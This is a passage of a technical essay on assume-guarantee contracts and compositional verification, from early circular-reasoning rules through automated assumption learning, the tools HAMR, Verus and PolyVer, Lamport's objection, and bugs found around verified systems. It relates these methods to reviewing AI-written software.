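Researchers later used the same reasoning to split up the verification of finished systems. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system containing component M satisfies property P, provided that the system satisfies assumption A. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh, in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, give the simplest rule, in which "true" stands for no assumption at all:

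```
if     ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩                       (premise 1)
and    ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩                    (premise 2)
then   ⟨true⟩ M1 and M2 together ⟨P⟩
```

Suppose a client M1 writes to a file, and a server M2 lends out the lock on that file and makes backups between loans. The property P is that the client never writes during a backup. Each line below gives a state, the actions possible in it and the states they lead to:

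```
client M1
  idle        request -> waiting
  waiting     grant -> writing
  writing     write -> writing;  release -> idle

server M2
  free        request -> asked;  start -> copying
  asked       grant -> lent
  lent        release -> free
  copying     copied -> comparing
  comparing   matched -> logging
  logging     end -> free
```

The actions `request`, `grant` and `release` happen only when both components are ready for them, so a client that wants the lock during a backup has to wait. With a badly written server, P could fail through the sequence `start`, `request`, `grant`, `write`. The client therefore needs an assumption that loans and backups never overlap:

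```
assumption A
  open        grant -> on loan;  start -> backup
  on loan     release -> open
  backup      end -> open
```

A restricts only these four actions and allows all others at any time. To check premise 1, the reviewer combines the client with A instead of with the server. Only five combinations can occur:

| Client | Assumption A | Possible next actions |
|---|---|---|
| idle | open | request, start |
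| waiting | open | grant, start |
| writing | on loan | write, release |
| idle | backup | request, end |
| waiting | backup | end |

The client can write only while the file is on loan, when no backup is running, so P holds. For premise 2, the reviewer examines the server alone. The server's states `free` and `asked` correspond to `open` in A, `lent` corresponds to `on loan`, and the other three correspond to `backup`. A permits every action in the server's listing, so the server satisfies A. The rule then implies that P holds for the client and server together, although nobody has examined them together.

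In an example this small, A saves no work, because the client and server together have only six reachable states. But the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of components, so ten components with ten states each can have up to ten billion. If the server had a thousand backup states instead of three, checking the client would still involve the same five combinations. If someone rewrites the backup procedure, only premise 2 needs checking again.

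### When each component relies on the other

Premise 2 requires M2 to satisfy the assumption A without making any assumption of its own, which many components can't do. In the greatest common divisor example, components A and B each need the same assumption about the other. One reviewer assumes that B is correct and approves A, the other assumes that A is correct and approves B, and together they conclude that both are correct. *A Logical View of Composition* (Abadi and Plotkin, 1993) calls this reasoning "obviously (and intriguingly) circular" and notes that it is not valid in general.

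Abadi and Lamport's 1993 paper shows when it works and when it doesn't, using two systems connected by wires. System 1 does nothing until it receives a 2, and then it sends a 1. System 2 does nothing until it receives a 1, and then it sends a 2. These two systems satisfy both of the following pairs of contracts:

| | Contract of system 1 | Contract of system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Never sends a 1, if it never receives a 2 | Never sends a 2, if it never receives a 1 |
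| Liveness | Eventually sends a 1, if it eventually receives a 2 | Eventually sends a 2, if it eventually receives a 1 |

The circular argument leads to the true conclusion that neither system ever sends anything when it is applied to the safety contracts. But applying it to the liveness contracts leads to the false conclusion that both eventually send something, when each actually waits forever for the other.

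The safety conclusion holds by induction over time steps. At the start, neither system has sent anything. If neither has sent anything up to step n, then neither has received anything, so both assumptions still hold and neither system sends anything at step n + 1. The first system to break its guarantee would therefore have to do so while its assumption was still true.

There is no step at which a liveness guarantee first fails. However long system 1 has been silent, it could still send a 1 later, so the induction has no first failure to rule out. Abadi and Lamport call these failures "sins of omission".

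The induction also requires careful wording of the contract. If a contract only requires the guarantee to hold if the assumption does, it allows a run in which a component breaks its guarantee first and its environment breaks the assumption afterward. Two components could then both break their guarantees and still satisfy their contracts, because each failure breaks the other component's assumption. Abadi and Lamport's 1995 paper therefore requires a component to satisfy its guarantee up to step n + 1 if its environment satisfies the assumption up to step n. This rules out no realistic component, since a component could exploit the looser wording only by predicting that its environment would break the assumption.

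With this wording, they prove a Composition Theorem. Its two main conditions are that the whole system's assumption, together with all the components' guarantees, implies each component's assumption and the whole system's guarantee. In practice the assumptions have to be safety properties, but the guarantees can include liveness. In their example, they connect two queues that hold N items each and prove that the pair acts as one queue of 2N + 1, with the extra item in transit between them. Even here they had to add the condition that the outputs of different components never change at the same instant, because the queues' own contracts allowed simultaneous changes.

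By 1995 Abadi and Lamport had applied this theorem only to toy examples, and they thought most practical work would not need it. The theorem is meant for reusable components whose future environment is unknown. If a component belongs to one known system, its environment is the other components, and a related theorem about splitting up such a system is enough. This is probably the usual case when AI agents write all the parts of a single program.

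Components sometimes need to rely on each other for liveness. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, gives the example of a processor that executes several instructions at once. An instruction can't finish until its inputs arrive, and those inputs are the results of other instructions. A proof that every result eventually appears must therefore assume that inputs eventually arrive, and vice versa.

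McMillan's rule makes the induction explicit. To prove property Q at time t, a reviewer may assume property P only up to time t − 1. Some assumptions can extend to time t, but every circle of assumptions must include at least one such delay. In the processor, the instruction that produces a value always enters at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it, so the proof for an instruction entering at time t needs only the results of instructions that entered earlier. The two systems that wait for each other fail this test because at time 0 there is nothing earlier to assume, and one would have to send without having received anything.

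McMillan's tool reduced the processor proof to five automatic checks that took 3.2 seconds altogether on a 1999 computer. The result covers any number of registers and execution units, provided that the circuits that allocate resources treat all requests fairly. But Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) showed that several such rules cannot prove every true property.

### Contracts as pairs of sets

Benveniste and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, turn contracts into pairs that people can combine and compare by formula. A behavior is a complete record of the values at the components' interfaces. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviors that meet the assumption and G is the set that meet the guarantee. For example, suppose an amplifier powers a motor:

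```
amplifier   A1: input at most 10 volts     G1: output at most 20 volts
motor       A2: supply at most 25 volts    G2: speed at most 50 turns a second
```

A component with a set of possible behaviors M satisfies its contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that whenever the assumption A holds, so does the guarantee G. The contract leaves open what the amplifier does with an input of 15 volts. Champion and Tinelli (2020), in *Reactive Systems and the Lustre Language*, add that a reviewer may replace a component with its contract only if whatever uses the component always meets the contract's assumption.

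A contract doesn't restrict behaviors that break the assumption, so adding all of them to G doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. A contract in this form is called saturated, and the test becomes M ⊆ G. For example, G1 becomes "the input is above 10 volts, or the output is at most 20".

Contract (A′, G′) refines contract (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, which means it assumes less and guarantees more. An amplifier that accepts up to 12 volts and never puts out more than 18 volts would refine the contract above. Anyone could install it without reviewing the motor again. Liskov and Wing's rule for subclasses has the same form.

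For two saturated contracts, the composition is

G = G1 ∩ G2

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ not-G

The formula for G means that the two components together deliver both guarantees. The formula for A means that the environment must meet both assumptions, except in cases that the components' own guarantees already rule out. For the amplifier and motor, the environment has to keep the input at or below 10 volts. It doesn't have to limit the motor's supply, because the amplifier's guarantee discharges that assumption. A behavior with an acceptable input and more than 25 volts at the motor would break G1, which puts it in not-G and therefore in A.

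If the amplifier guaranteed only 30 volts, a behavior with 28 volts at the motor would break A2 without breaking either guarantee, so the composed assumption would exclude it. Nobody outside the pair controls that voltage, so the two parts don't fit together. The formula also avoids the false conclusion about the two systems that wait for each other. The behavior where both stay silent is in G, because both assumptions fail, but it is not in A, so the composed contract guarantees nothing about it.

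In *Interface Automata*, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2001) put the assumption and guarantee into one state machine that distinguishes inputs from outputs. If the machine does not accept an input in a certain state, the component assumes that nobody will send it then. For example, a lock server that accepts `release` only while a client holds the lock assumes that clients never release a lock they don't hold. An early `release` is an error, whereas in the client and server example above the client would just have to wait.

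To combine two interface automata, a tool finds every state in which one component sends something the other can't accept. It then removes every state from which the pair could reach such an error without any action by the environment. The components are compatible if the starting state is not removed, because at least one environment can then use them safely. The remaining machine shows what that environment must avoid, so nobody has to write the assumption separately. Interface automata describe the order of messages compactly. Unlike a pair of sets, however, their basic form can't express values, such as the amplifier's voltage, or guarantees that something eventually happens.

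### Finding the assumption automatically

The basic rule doesn't tell anyone how to find A. Giannakopoulou and colleagues attribute the limited practical impact of earlier methods to the human work involved in writing assumptions. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) automated this step with L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from examples of what it should allow and forbid. Their procedure also uses a model checker, a verifier that explores every state a system can reach. It works as follows:

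1. L* generates sequences of actions at the interface. The tool runs each sequence on M1 and checks whether P could fail. If P can't fail, A should allow the sequence. From these answers, L* builds a candidate for A.
2. The model checker tests premise 1, that M1 satisfies P under A. If the test fails, A allows too much, and L* uses the failing sequence to build a stricter candidate.
3. If premise 1 holds, the model checker tests premise 2, that M2 satisfies A. If that holds too, P is true of the whole system and the search ends.
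4. If premise 2 fails, M2 can produce a sequence that A forbids. The tool runs this sequence on M1. If P fails, the system has a real bug. Otherwise A was too strict, so L* loosens it and the process repeats from step 2.

In the file example, the first candidate might allow everything. Premise 1 fails on the sequence `start`, `request`, `grant`, `write`, so the next candidate forbids a grant during a backup. That one fails on `request`, `grant`, `start`, `write`, so the next also forbids starting a backup during a loan, and both premises hold. A candidate that banned backups entirely would pass premise 1 but fail premise 2 on the single action `start`. The client does nothing wrong after `start`, so the tool would loosen the candidate instead of reporting a bug. For finite-state systems, this process always ends.

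Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried this approach at NASA on the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover. The part of the software that carries out plans uses several concurrent threads. One of them, called the Executive, shares a variable with another that monitors conditions. The developer required that once the Executive reads the variable, the monitoring thread must not read it until the Executive has cleared it.

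The researchers translated the developers' design diagrams into about 700 lines of a modeling language, and their tool generated an assumption with six states. Under this assumption, whenever the Executive reads the variable after taking a certain lock, it must keep the lock until it clears the variable. The Executive did not satisfy this assumption. If it decided the variable referred to an irrelevant condition, it went into a waiting state, which automatically released the lock. The developer had expected the assumption to hold. The team fixed the bug by having the Executive clear the variable earlier.

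They then checked a 7,200-line Java version of the program against the same assumption. The whole-system and part-by-part checks found the same bug. After the researchers fixed it, the whole system passed, but premise 1 unexpectedly failed. On the developer's advice, they had built a second assumption into the design model, that the Executive always holds the lock when it uses the variable. This was missing from the assumption they carried over to the code. Once they added it, the proof succeeded. The part-by-part check had exposed a dependency that the whole-system check did not reveal, since the code happened to satisfy the missing assumption.

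The part-by-part proof of the corrected program took about 7 minutes and a peak of 256 megabytes of memory, compared with 12 minutes and 953 megabytes for the whole program. On the faulty version, the whole-system check found the bug in 10 seconds, so splitting the program helped prove that no bug remained but did not help find one. The comparison covers only two threads and a one-step plan, because anything larger made the whole-system check run out of memory. The researchers still wrote the design model and the code connecting it to the Java program by hand.

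### Where component proofs and system proofs meet

In current tools, the proofs of the components and the proof of the system can be entirely separate. The documentation of HAMR, a tool that generates code for embedded systems from design models, works through a pipeline of seven components written in Rust. The first component produces a pair of numbers, x and y, each between −100 and 100, and the second separates them. One component then adds 1 to x, and the next limits the result to between −100 and 100. Another component subtracts 1 from y. The last two components merge the numbers and consume them, and the consumer assumes both are between −200 and 200.

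Verus, a verifier for Rust, checks each component's code against its contract. A separate system proof then uses only the contracts. HAMR compiles the components so that the system proof cannot refer to their code, so the tool enforces local review.

The merging component's contract guarantees only that its outputs equal its inputs, so the consumer's assumption about their range doesn't follow from its neighbor's contract alone. The system proof has to track the range through the pipeline. After the addition, x is between −99 and 101, and after the next component it is back between −100 and 100. After the subtraction, y is between −101 and 99. Both are well within the consumer's limits.

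The pipeline runs in repeating cycles, so the proof is an induction over cycles. HAMR generates small proof obligations that cover the following points:

- The initial state satisfies whatever the proof assumes at the start of a cycle.
- Before each component runs, the facts established so far imply its precondition.
- After it runs, those facts, its guarantee and its frame condition imply the next facts.
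- At a connection where the receiver has an assumption about the values it is sent, the sender's guarantee implies that assumption.
- The two branches don't disturb each other's facts, and running them in either order gives the same result.
- The facts at the end of a cycle imply those needed at the start of the next.

Verus automatically proves all 111 obligations for four properties of this pipeline. Three obligations are shared, and each property adds 27. The proof of each property uses only that property's facts and the contracts it needs, so adding another property doesn't complicate the existing proofs.

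HAMR's documentation lists four assumptions in the trusted base of the system proof. The separate component proofs establish the first two, that each component meets its contract when it starts and that it does so whenever it runs. The third is that the component proofs and the system proof use the same contracts. HAMR generates both copies from one source, which prevents the mismatch that can arise when two human reviewers read a contract differently. The fourth, which no proof covers, is that the real system runs components as the model describes, with fixed inputs during each run and no hidden writes. If the running system ever violates a proved property, an engineer can look for the fault in these assumptions or in the hardware instead of rechecking the whole argument.

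Contracts can also connect parts when no single verifier can read all of them. *PolyVer* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) verifies systems written partly in C and partly in Rust. A language model writes a contract for each function, a verifier for that function's language checks the function against it, and a model checker checks the whole system using only the contracts.

One of the paper's examples is a train that requests permission to pass from a controller. The controller answers at random if the request number is below 3 and answers yes otherwise. The first proposed contract stated that the answer is yes exactly when the number is at least 3. The C verifier rejected it because request 1 may also get a yes. The second contract stated that the number is below 3 or the answer is yes. This was true but too weak. It allowed the system check to produce a run in which the controller changed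 the request number from 2 to 10. The real code can't do that, so the tool requested a stronger contract, and the third version added a frame condition, which states that the request number stays the same.

The language model does not have to be trusted, because mistakes in its contracts can only make checks fail. Using o1-mini, an OpenAI language model from 2024, PolyVer verified all 22 programs in an existing benchmark set. An earlier tool that translates everything into one model verified 21 and was usually faster, because PolyVer spent most of its time writing contracts. Chen and colleagues describe these programs as arguably toy examples, and the longest has 64 lines of C.

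## The objection that composition adds work: how large contracts and assumptions become

Leslie Lamport, who proved the Composition Theorem with Abadi, thought that the extra work of proving components separately was rarely worthwhile. His paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* (1998) argues that splitting a proof between components can only increase the total work of proving a system correct. He objects to letting the boundaries between components decide where a proof is divided, but not to dividing proofs into steps, which all mathematicians do.

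A direct proof about a system of n components uses one invariant for the whole system. Every step of the system is a step by some component, so the proof has n cases, each showing that one component's steps preserve the invariant. A proof by components also has n cases, each showing that one component meets its guarantee under its assumption. But it also requires writing the n assumptions, proving that the guarantees imply each of them, and checking that the composition theorem applies. Lamport concluded that even in the best case, a proof by components has the same steps as the direct proof in a different order.

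His example is a clock whose hour and minute displays never change at the same instant, so it briefly reads 8:00 or 9:59 on the way from 8:59 to 9:00. If the two displays are separate components, the hour display's specification allows the minute display to change in any way at any time, so it implies almost nothing about the pair. The hour display's reviewer needs an assumption about the minutes, and somebody has to write it and prove it from the minute display's specification. In a direct proof, the reviewer would just use the minute display's rules.

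In a later note on *Composition*, Lamport called the whole approach "rather silly" and gave the example of mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use a resource at the same time. Designers find an invariant for the whole system and show that each process preserves it, rather than designing the processes separately and hoping that they exclude each other.

Lamport allowed two exceptions. The extra work is worthwhile if a computer does most of it, for example when a model checker can handle each component but not the whole system. A separate proof is also unavoidable for a component that people will use in several systems, though in 1997 he doubted that engineers would bother with such proofs within the next 15 years.

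### Why the size of contracts decides the argument

Lamport also proposed two rules of thumb: the length of a proof is proportional to the length of the system's description multiplied by the length of the invariant, and the length of the invariant is proportional to that of the description. The length of a proof therefore grows with the square of the description's length. He expected the proof for a 1,900-line description of part of a new computer to be about 1,500 times as long as the proof for a 50-line caching algorithm. He thought a clever new abstraction would rarely shorten a proof by more than a factor of five.

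The objection applies to one assumption in the linear formula for local review work, that a few short contracts can replace an invariant describing the whole system. In a direct proof, each of the n cases uses that invariant, so both the number of cases and the material for each case grow with n, and the total work grows with the square of n. If each contract has to describe the state of every other module, the contracts repeat the global invariant n times and the work is quadratic again.

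Lamport was counting the work of writing proofs, not reviewing them. When a verifier checks everything, a person relying on the result can ignore the inner assumptions. If an AI system also writes those assumptions, nearly all the extra work falls under his exception for computers. His objection applies more directly to people who review modules by hand, because every added assumption gives them more text to read and judge. The objection also concerns only the first proof. Contracts are better for later changes, because any change to the global invariant means checking all n cases again.

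### Experiments with splitting

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested whether splitting a system helps when verification is fully automated. They used the methods for learning assumptions automatically and two verifiers. FLAVERS checks concurrent programs by analysing the flow of control through them, and LTSA explores the states of communicating state machines. For each system and property, they tried every way of dividing the system into two groups of components. They then added more copies of the repeated components to see how each division performed as the system grew.

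One of the systems, Gas Station, models a self-service station with an operator, two pumps and several customers. Another, Chiron, models a graphical user interface in which a dispatcher notifies "artists" of events. An earlier version of the study checked four properties of Gas Station and nine of Chiron. With three customers, Gas Station has six components and 31 ways to divide them into two groups. With five artists, Chiron has eleven components and 1,023 possible divisions. Trying every division is far too slow for everyday use, but it means that a poor choice of division can't explain the results.

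Splitting allowed the tools to verify larger systems in only a few cases, and even then the systems were only a few sizes larger than those the tools could handle whole. The researchers called these results discouraging.

*Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008), which Cobleigh co-wrote, responded to the earlier version and described its results more favorably. For most of the properties, learning assumptions had worked better than checking the whole system, and the assumptions had a single state. A one-state assumption permits or forbids each action regardless of what happened before, so it is very easy to read. The two descriptions are compatible, because a method can do better on a given system without being able to handle a much larger one.

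Păsăreanu and colleagues then tried to improve the method on some of the properties where it had performed badly. Their most effective change was to leave actions out of the assumption. In one example, a server lends a resource to two clients, who can request it, receive it and give it back. An assumption that includes all these actions has eight states, but one without the requests has three, because requests don't affect who holds the resource.

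Leaving out too many actions causes false alarms. If the assumption omits client 2's return of the resource, a proper handover looks the same as a double loan. The tool reruns each failing sequence with every action included. If the failure disappears, the tool adds one or more of the missing actions and tries again. In a model of flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, with three users competing for shared resources, this method reduced the largest assumption from 377 states to 8.

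They also divided systems into all their components instead of into two groups, and tried several rules for combining the results. The table compares the simplest rule, using the shorter assumptions, with checking the whole system.

| System | Whole system, seconds | Part by part, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gas Station, 5 customers | 0.8 | 46.9 |
| Chiron, 5 artists, all notified before the next event | 1.2 | 6.6 |
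| Chiron, 5 artists, none notified before the event arrives | 1.5 | Did not finish |
| Mars rover, 2 users | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Mars rover, 5 users | 27.7 | 35.2 |
| Mars rover, 6 users | Ran out of memory | 91.8 |

Checking the whole system was faster in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was the largest rover model, which the tool could check only in parts. The rover results suggest that checking in parts is slower until the whole system becomes too large to check, and then it is the only option. AI-written software with thousands of modules is far beyond that size, so whether the assumptions stay small matters more than the slow times on small models.

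The order in which the tool took the components also affected the size of the assumptions. The researchers wanted the order with the smallest interfaces, but larger systems had too many orders to generate, so they sometimes reused the best order from a smaller version. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) had met a similar problem a decade earlier in *You assume, we guarantee*. They found that success depended critically on constructing suitable abstraction modules, simplified stand-ins for parts of the system.

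Păsăreanu and colleagues generally didn't get better results from circular rules, in which components rely on each other, though another symmetric rule solved some cases that the simplest rule could not. But Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, found that a different circular rule produced significantly smaller assumptions than a non-circular one in every case he compared.

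### What the theorems rule out

A proof rule is sound if it never proves anything false, and complete if it can prove everything true. Reviewers need soundness. Incompleteness is less dangerous, but it can make contracts longer, because a correct system may fail its checks until someone adds to the contracts.

Here is a small illustration, in which x and y both start at 0:

```
component 1 (changes only x)     component 2 (changes only y)
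  repeat forever                   repeat forever
    x := y                           y := x
```

Suppose the whole-system specification is that x is never 3, which is true because both numbers stay at 0. If each reviewer may assume only what the specification states, the reviewer of component 1 knows nothing about y and can't rule out that component 1 will copy a 3 from it. The proof works once the contracts also state that y is never 3, because each component then avoids 3 as long as the other has avoided it so far, and the usual induction over steps applies. The added statement is an auxiliary assertion, which is necessary for the proof but isn't part of the final claim.

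Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) proved in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* that several circular rules are incomplete, and gave a new circular rule that is both sound and complete. They also showed how to convert proofs efficiently between their circular and non-circular rules, so letting components rely on each other probably doesn't make proofs dramatically shorter. They later showed that the auxiliary assertions only have to describe the interface between components, so the contracts need not reveal internal details. Somebody still has to find these assertions, which may be "highly non-trivial" (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2000).

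*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) proves the general limit stated in its title. The example above gives an intuition for it. Suppose a new version of component 2 sets y to 3. Component 1 copies the 3 and the specification fails. But neither version of component 2 ever changes x, so both pass any separate check that tests only whether the component keeps x from becoming 3. A rule based on such checks must either accept both systems, which makes it unsound, or reject both, which makes it incomplete.

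Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that Maier's theorem doesn't apply to rules with extra assumptions that appear in the proof but not in its conclusion, so it doesn't contradict the complete rule that Namjoshi and Trefler found. The theorem rules out a circular method that checks components separately, uses only the statements in the final claim, and still proves every true claim. Some systems therefore need contracts with statements that no user asked for. Amla, Emerson and colleagues observe in *Abstract Patterns of Compositional Reasoning* (2003) that the restrictions that keep circular methods sound usually also make them incomplete.

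On the search for small assumptions, Păsăreanu and colleagues also cite a proof that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of actions that removes all the false alarms seen so far. Adding any one of several actions may remove a given false alarm, and the hard part is removing them all with as few actions as possible. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in polynomial time. A tool may still quickly find an assumption that is small enough. The shortcuts that reduced 377 states to 8 take little computation, but they don't guarantee the smallest set.

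Some assumptions cannot be written as a small state machine. Suppose a component sends any ten-bit number and then repeats it, and the receiver fails if the copies differ. The assumption must permit all 1,024 correct messages and forbid every incorrect one. Halfway through a message, the state machine must be in a different state for each possible first number, so it needs at least 1,024 states. In words, the assumption is "the second number equals the first". The experiments above measured size in states, so they may overstate how much a person would have to read if the contracts were in a richer language.

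### How contracts behave in real projects

Evidence from large proofs gives some support to Lamport's square law. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) studied proofs about seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and two other large verification projects. Together these contain 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof. The study measured the size of a formal statement by the number of definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. Proof size consistently grew with the square of statement size.

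Under this relationship, splitting a statement could either shorten or lengthen the total proof. Suppose the length of a proof in lines is exactly the square of the number of definitions in its statement. A statement with 100 definitions has a proof of 10,000 lines, while ten separate statements with 10 definitions each need only 1,000 lines in total. But if each of the ten still depends on 50 definitions, the total rises to 25,000 lines. In this example, splitting shortens the total only if each part needs fewer than about 32 of the original 100 definitions. The study found a correlation across existing lemmas, which doesn't establish how much shorter a particular proof would become if someone divided it.

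*Contracts in Practice* (Estler et al., 2014) analysed the contracts that programmers wrote for ordinary software, across more than 7,700 revisions of 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java. In most projects, more than 33% of the program elements that could have contracts had them, and this share tended to remain stable. Contracts also changed much less than the code that implemented them, so repeated reviews stay short.

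However, these contracts were mostly partial descriptions that a program could check as it ran. A contract that states very little rarely needs to change, so the stability of these contracts doesn't show that complete ones would be equally stable. The developers of these projects had also chosen to use contracts.

A partial contract can be enough if it covers everything the callers need. In the earlier search program, `lookup` uses `find` only to learn whether a value is present. For that caller, the contract of `find` could leave out the value's position and guarantee only that the result is negative exactly when the value is absent. One recent tool for checking changes to C programs infers contracts of this kind. When its developers tried to strengthen the contracts beyond what the callers needed, most of the contracts barely changed.

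So stopping at what the caller needs seems to lose little, at least compared with the strongest contracts this tool can find. The comparison measured how much the contracts guarantee, not how long they are. A contract that suits only today's callers may also need to change when someone adds a new caller. For example, a caller that displays the value's position would need the longer contract for `find`.

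Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, address Lamport's global invariant more directly. They argue that such invariants are complex mainly because every step of the system has to preserve them. Their method gives each component an assume-guarantee contract and finds a local invariant that only that component's steps have to preserve. Together, the local invariants form an invariant for the whole system, so nobody has to find one separately.

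In the earlier example of a client that writes to a file and a server that backs it up, the client's local invariant could be that it writes only while the file is on loan. The server's invariant would link the server's states to the assumption's three states, which are open, on loan and backup. In two case studies, Dardik and Kang found evidence that their method can infer invariants more efficiently than a search for a global one. That is an encouraging reply to Lamport, but two cases can't establish that local invariants usually stay short.

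### Which structures keep contracts small

The experiments by Păsăreanu and colleagues also show how assumptions grow as a system gains customers, artists or users. The table gives the largest number of states an assumption reached in each run.

| System, property and division | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron, none notified before the event arrives, two groups | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
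| Gas Station, correct change, two groups | Not tested | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mars rover, no driving while communicating, all components separate | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Chiron, none notified before the event arrives, all components separate, symmetric rule | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Chiron, all notified before the next event, two groups | 9 | 21 | 39 | 111 |

Assumptions stay the same size when the interface needs to convey only a fixed amount of information. Checking that Chiron notifies no artist too early probably requires recording only whether the event has arrived, however many artists there are. Checking that every artist has been notified is harder, probably because the assumption must record which ones are still waiting. The same program can therefore have a small assumption for one property and a large one for another.

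A central arbiter, such as the one that manages the rover's resources, also helps keep contracts small. The rover's assumption gained only two states with each additional user, so its size grew linearly with the number of users. But if every user's contract included an assumption of that size, the total reading would grow with the square of the number of users. Each user's contract stays bounded only if it describes that user's dealings with the arbiter and leaves out the other users. Where processes coordinate directly, as in Lamport's example of mutual exclusion, each contract may have to describe the whole protocol. Data structures that many modules can alter also make contracts longer, because the contracts must state which modules may change what, and when.

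Smaller modules don't always have smaller contracts. With three artists, the Chiron property about early notification needed a three-state assumption when the system was divided into two groups. When every component was separate, the assumption grew to 114 states under the simplest rule, and the check didn't finish within the half-hour limit. Components that constantly exchange detailed information may be easier to review together, so requiring AI systems to divide their work as finely as possible could make the contracts longer.

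## The objection that failures lie outside the contract

Local review checks only what the contracts specify. If no contract in a web server covers memory use, every module can pass its check and the server can still run out of memory and crash. People who take the third view of contracts argue that serious failures mostly come from gaps like this, so passing every check can make a system look safer than it is.

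The search and temperature programs have room for four kinds of gap:

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| An unstated assumption | With 32-bit integers, `find` can fail on a list of more than about a billion entries, but its contract doesn't limit the length |
| A false model of the environment | `report` assumes that the log lists readings in the order the sensor took them, but a network might deliver them out of order |
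| Behavior that users rely on without a promise | One version of `find` always returns the earliest match, a caller comes to depend on that, and a rewrite returns a later one |
| A property that doesn't carry over to the whole | Two functions each answer within 50 milliseconds alone, but take 100 when they share a processor |

Programmers know the problem of unpromised behavior as Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google. He observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whether or not the contract covers it. This weakens the main benefit of contracts in later reviews, which is that if someone rewrites a module's body and keeps its contract, only that module should need checking again. That holds only if callers rely solely on the contract. Dafny enforces this for the properties it proves, because it doesn't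 use the body of `find` when it checks a caller. Callers outside the proof have no such protection, and even a proved caller may come to depend on how fast `find` runs.

### Bugs around verified programs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. All three keep copies of data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi make the servers behave like a single machine, while Chapar provides the weaker guarantee that nobody sees an effect without its cause.

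The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote test cases and built a fuzzer, a tool that subjects a program to unusual conditions or damaged input. The fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. When the researchers found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They worked for more than eight months and searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. None of the 16 bugs they found were in the protocols.

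| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was already known to be true, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

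Most of the shim-layer bugs came from a false model of the environment. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, and its proof was valid under that assumption, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, a client stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered the "NA" packet again, and the server applied it again. A third client saw "Reply" next to "NA", which is the effect without its cause.

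One of the 11 bugs crashed code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function lists the entries that a lagging server has missed, calling itself once for each entry. The proof did not cover memory use, and the function ran out of stack memory, the space a program uses to track unfinished calls, when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

IronFleet had the kind of gap that Hyrum's law describes. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice. IronFleet's server carries it out only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. A banking program built on it could pay the same bill twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this behavior. They added a comment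 to the code to make this clear.

To see what proofs might prevent, Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems in real use. Twelve were protocol bugs, and every system had at least one. They warn against comparing bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more features. But protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so finding no protocol bugs in three verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked. The bugs they did find in the verified systems were concentrated in parts that typically have only a few hundred lines. This supports the claim that failures lie outside the contract, but it also narrows where to look for them.

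Fuzzing of an AI-written program had a similar result. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any input smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that leave the data unchanged. It also covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced, whereas an attacker can send a decompressor anything. Other proofs in the project cover the compression format and its checksums.

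*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how its author had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attack lean-zip. The author first removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might have given up if it knew the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which executed the code 105.8 million times. They found no memory errors in the code compiled from lean-zip, but they found two bugs outside the proofs.

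Both bugs involved a 156-byte ZIP file that listed a false size for its contents. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives had no theorems. It requested enough memory for the listed size, so a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into that space. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, when a fix was awaiting approval.

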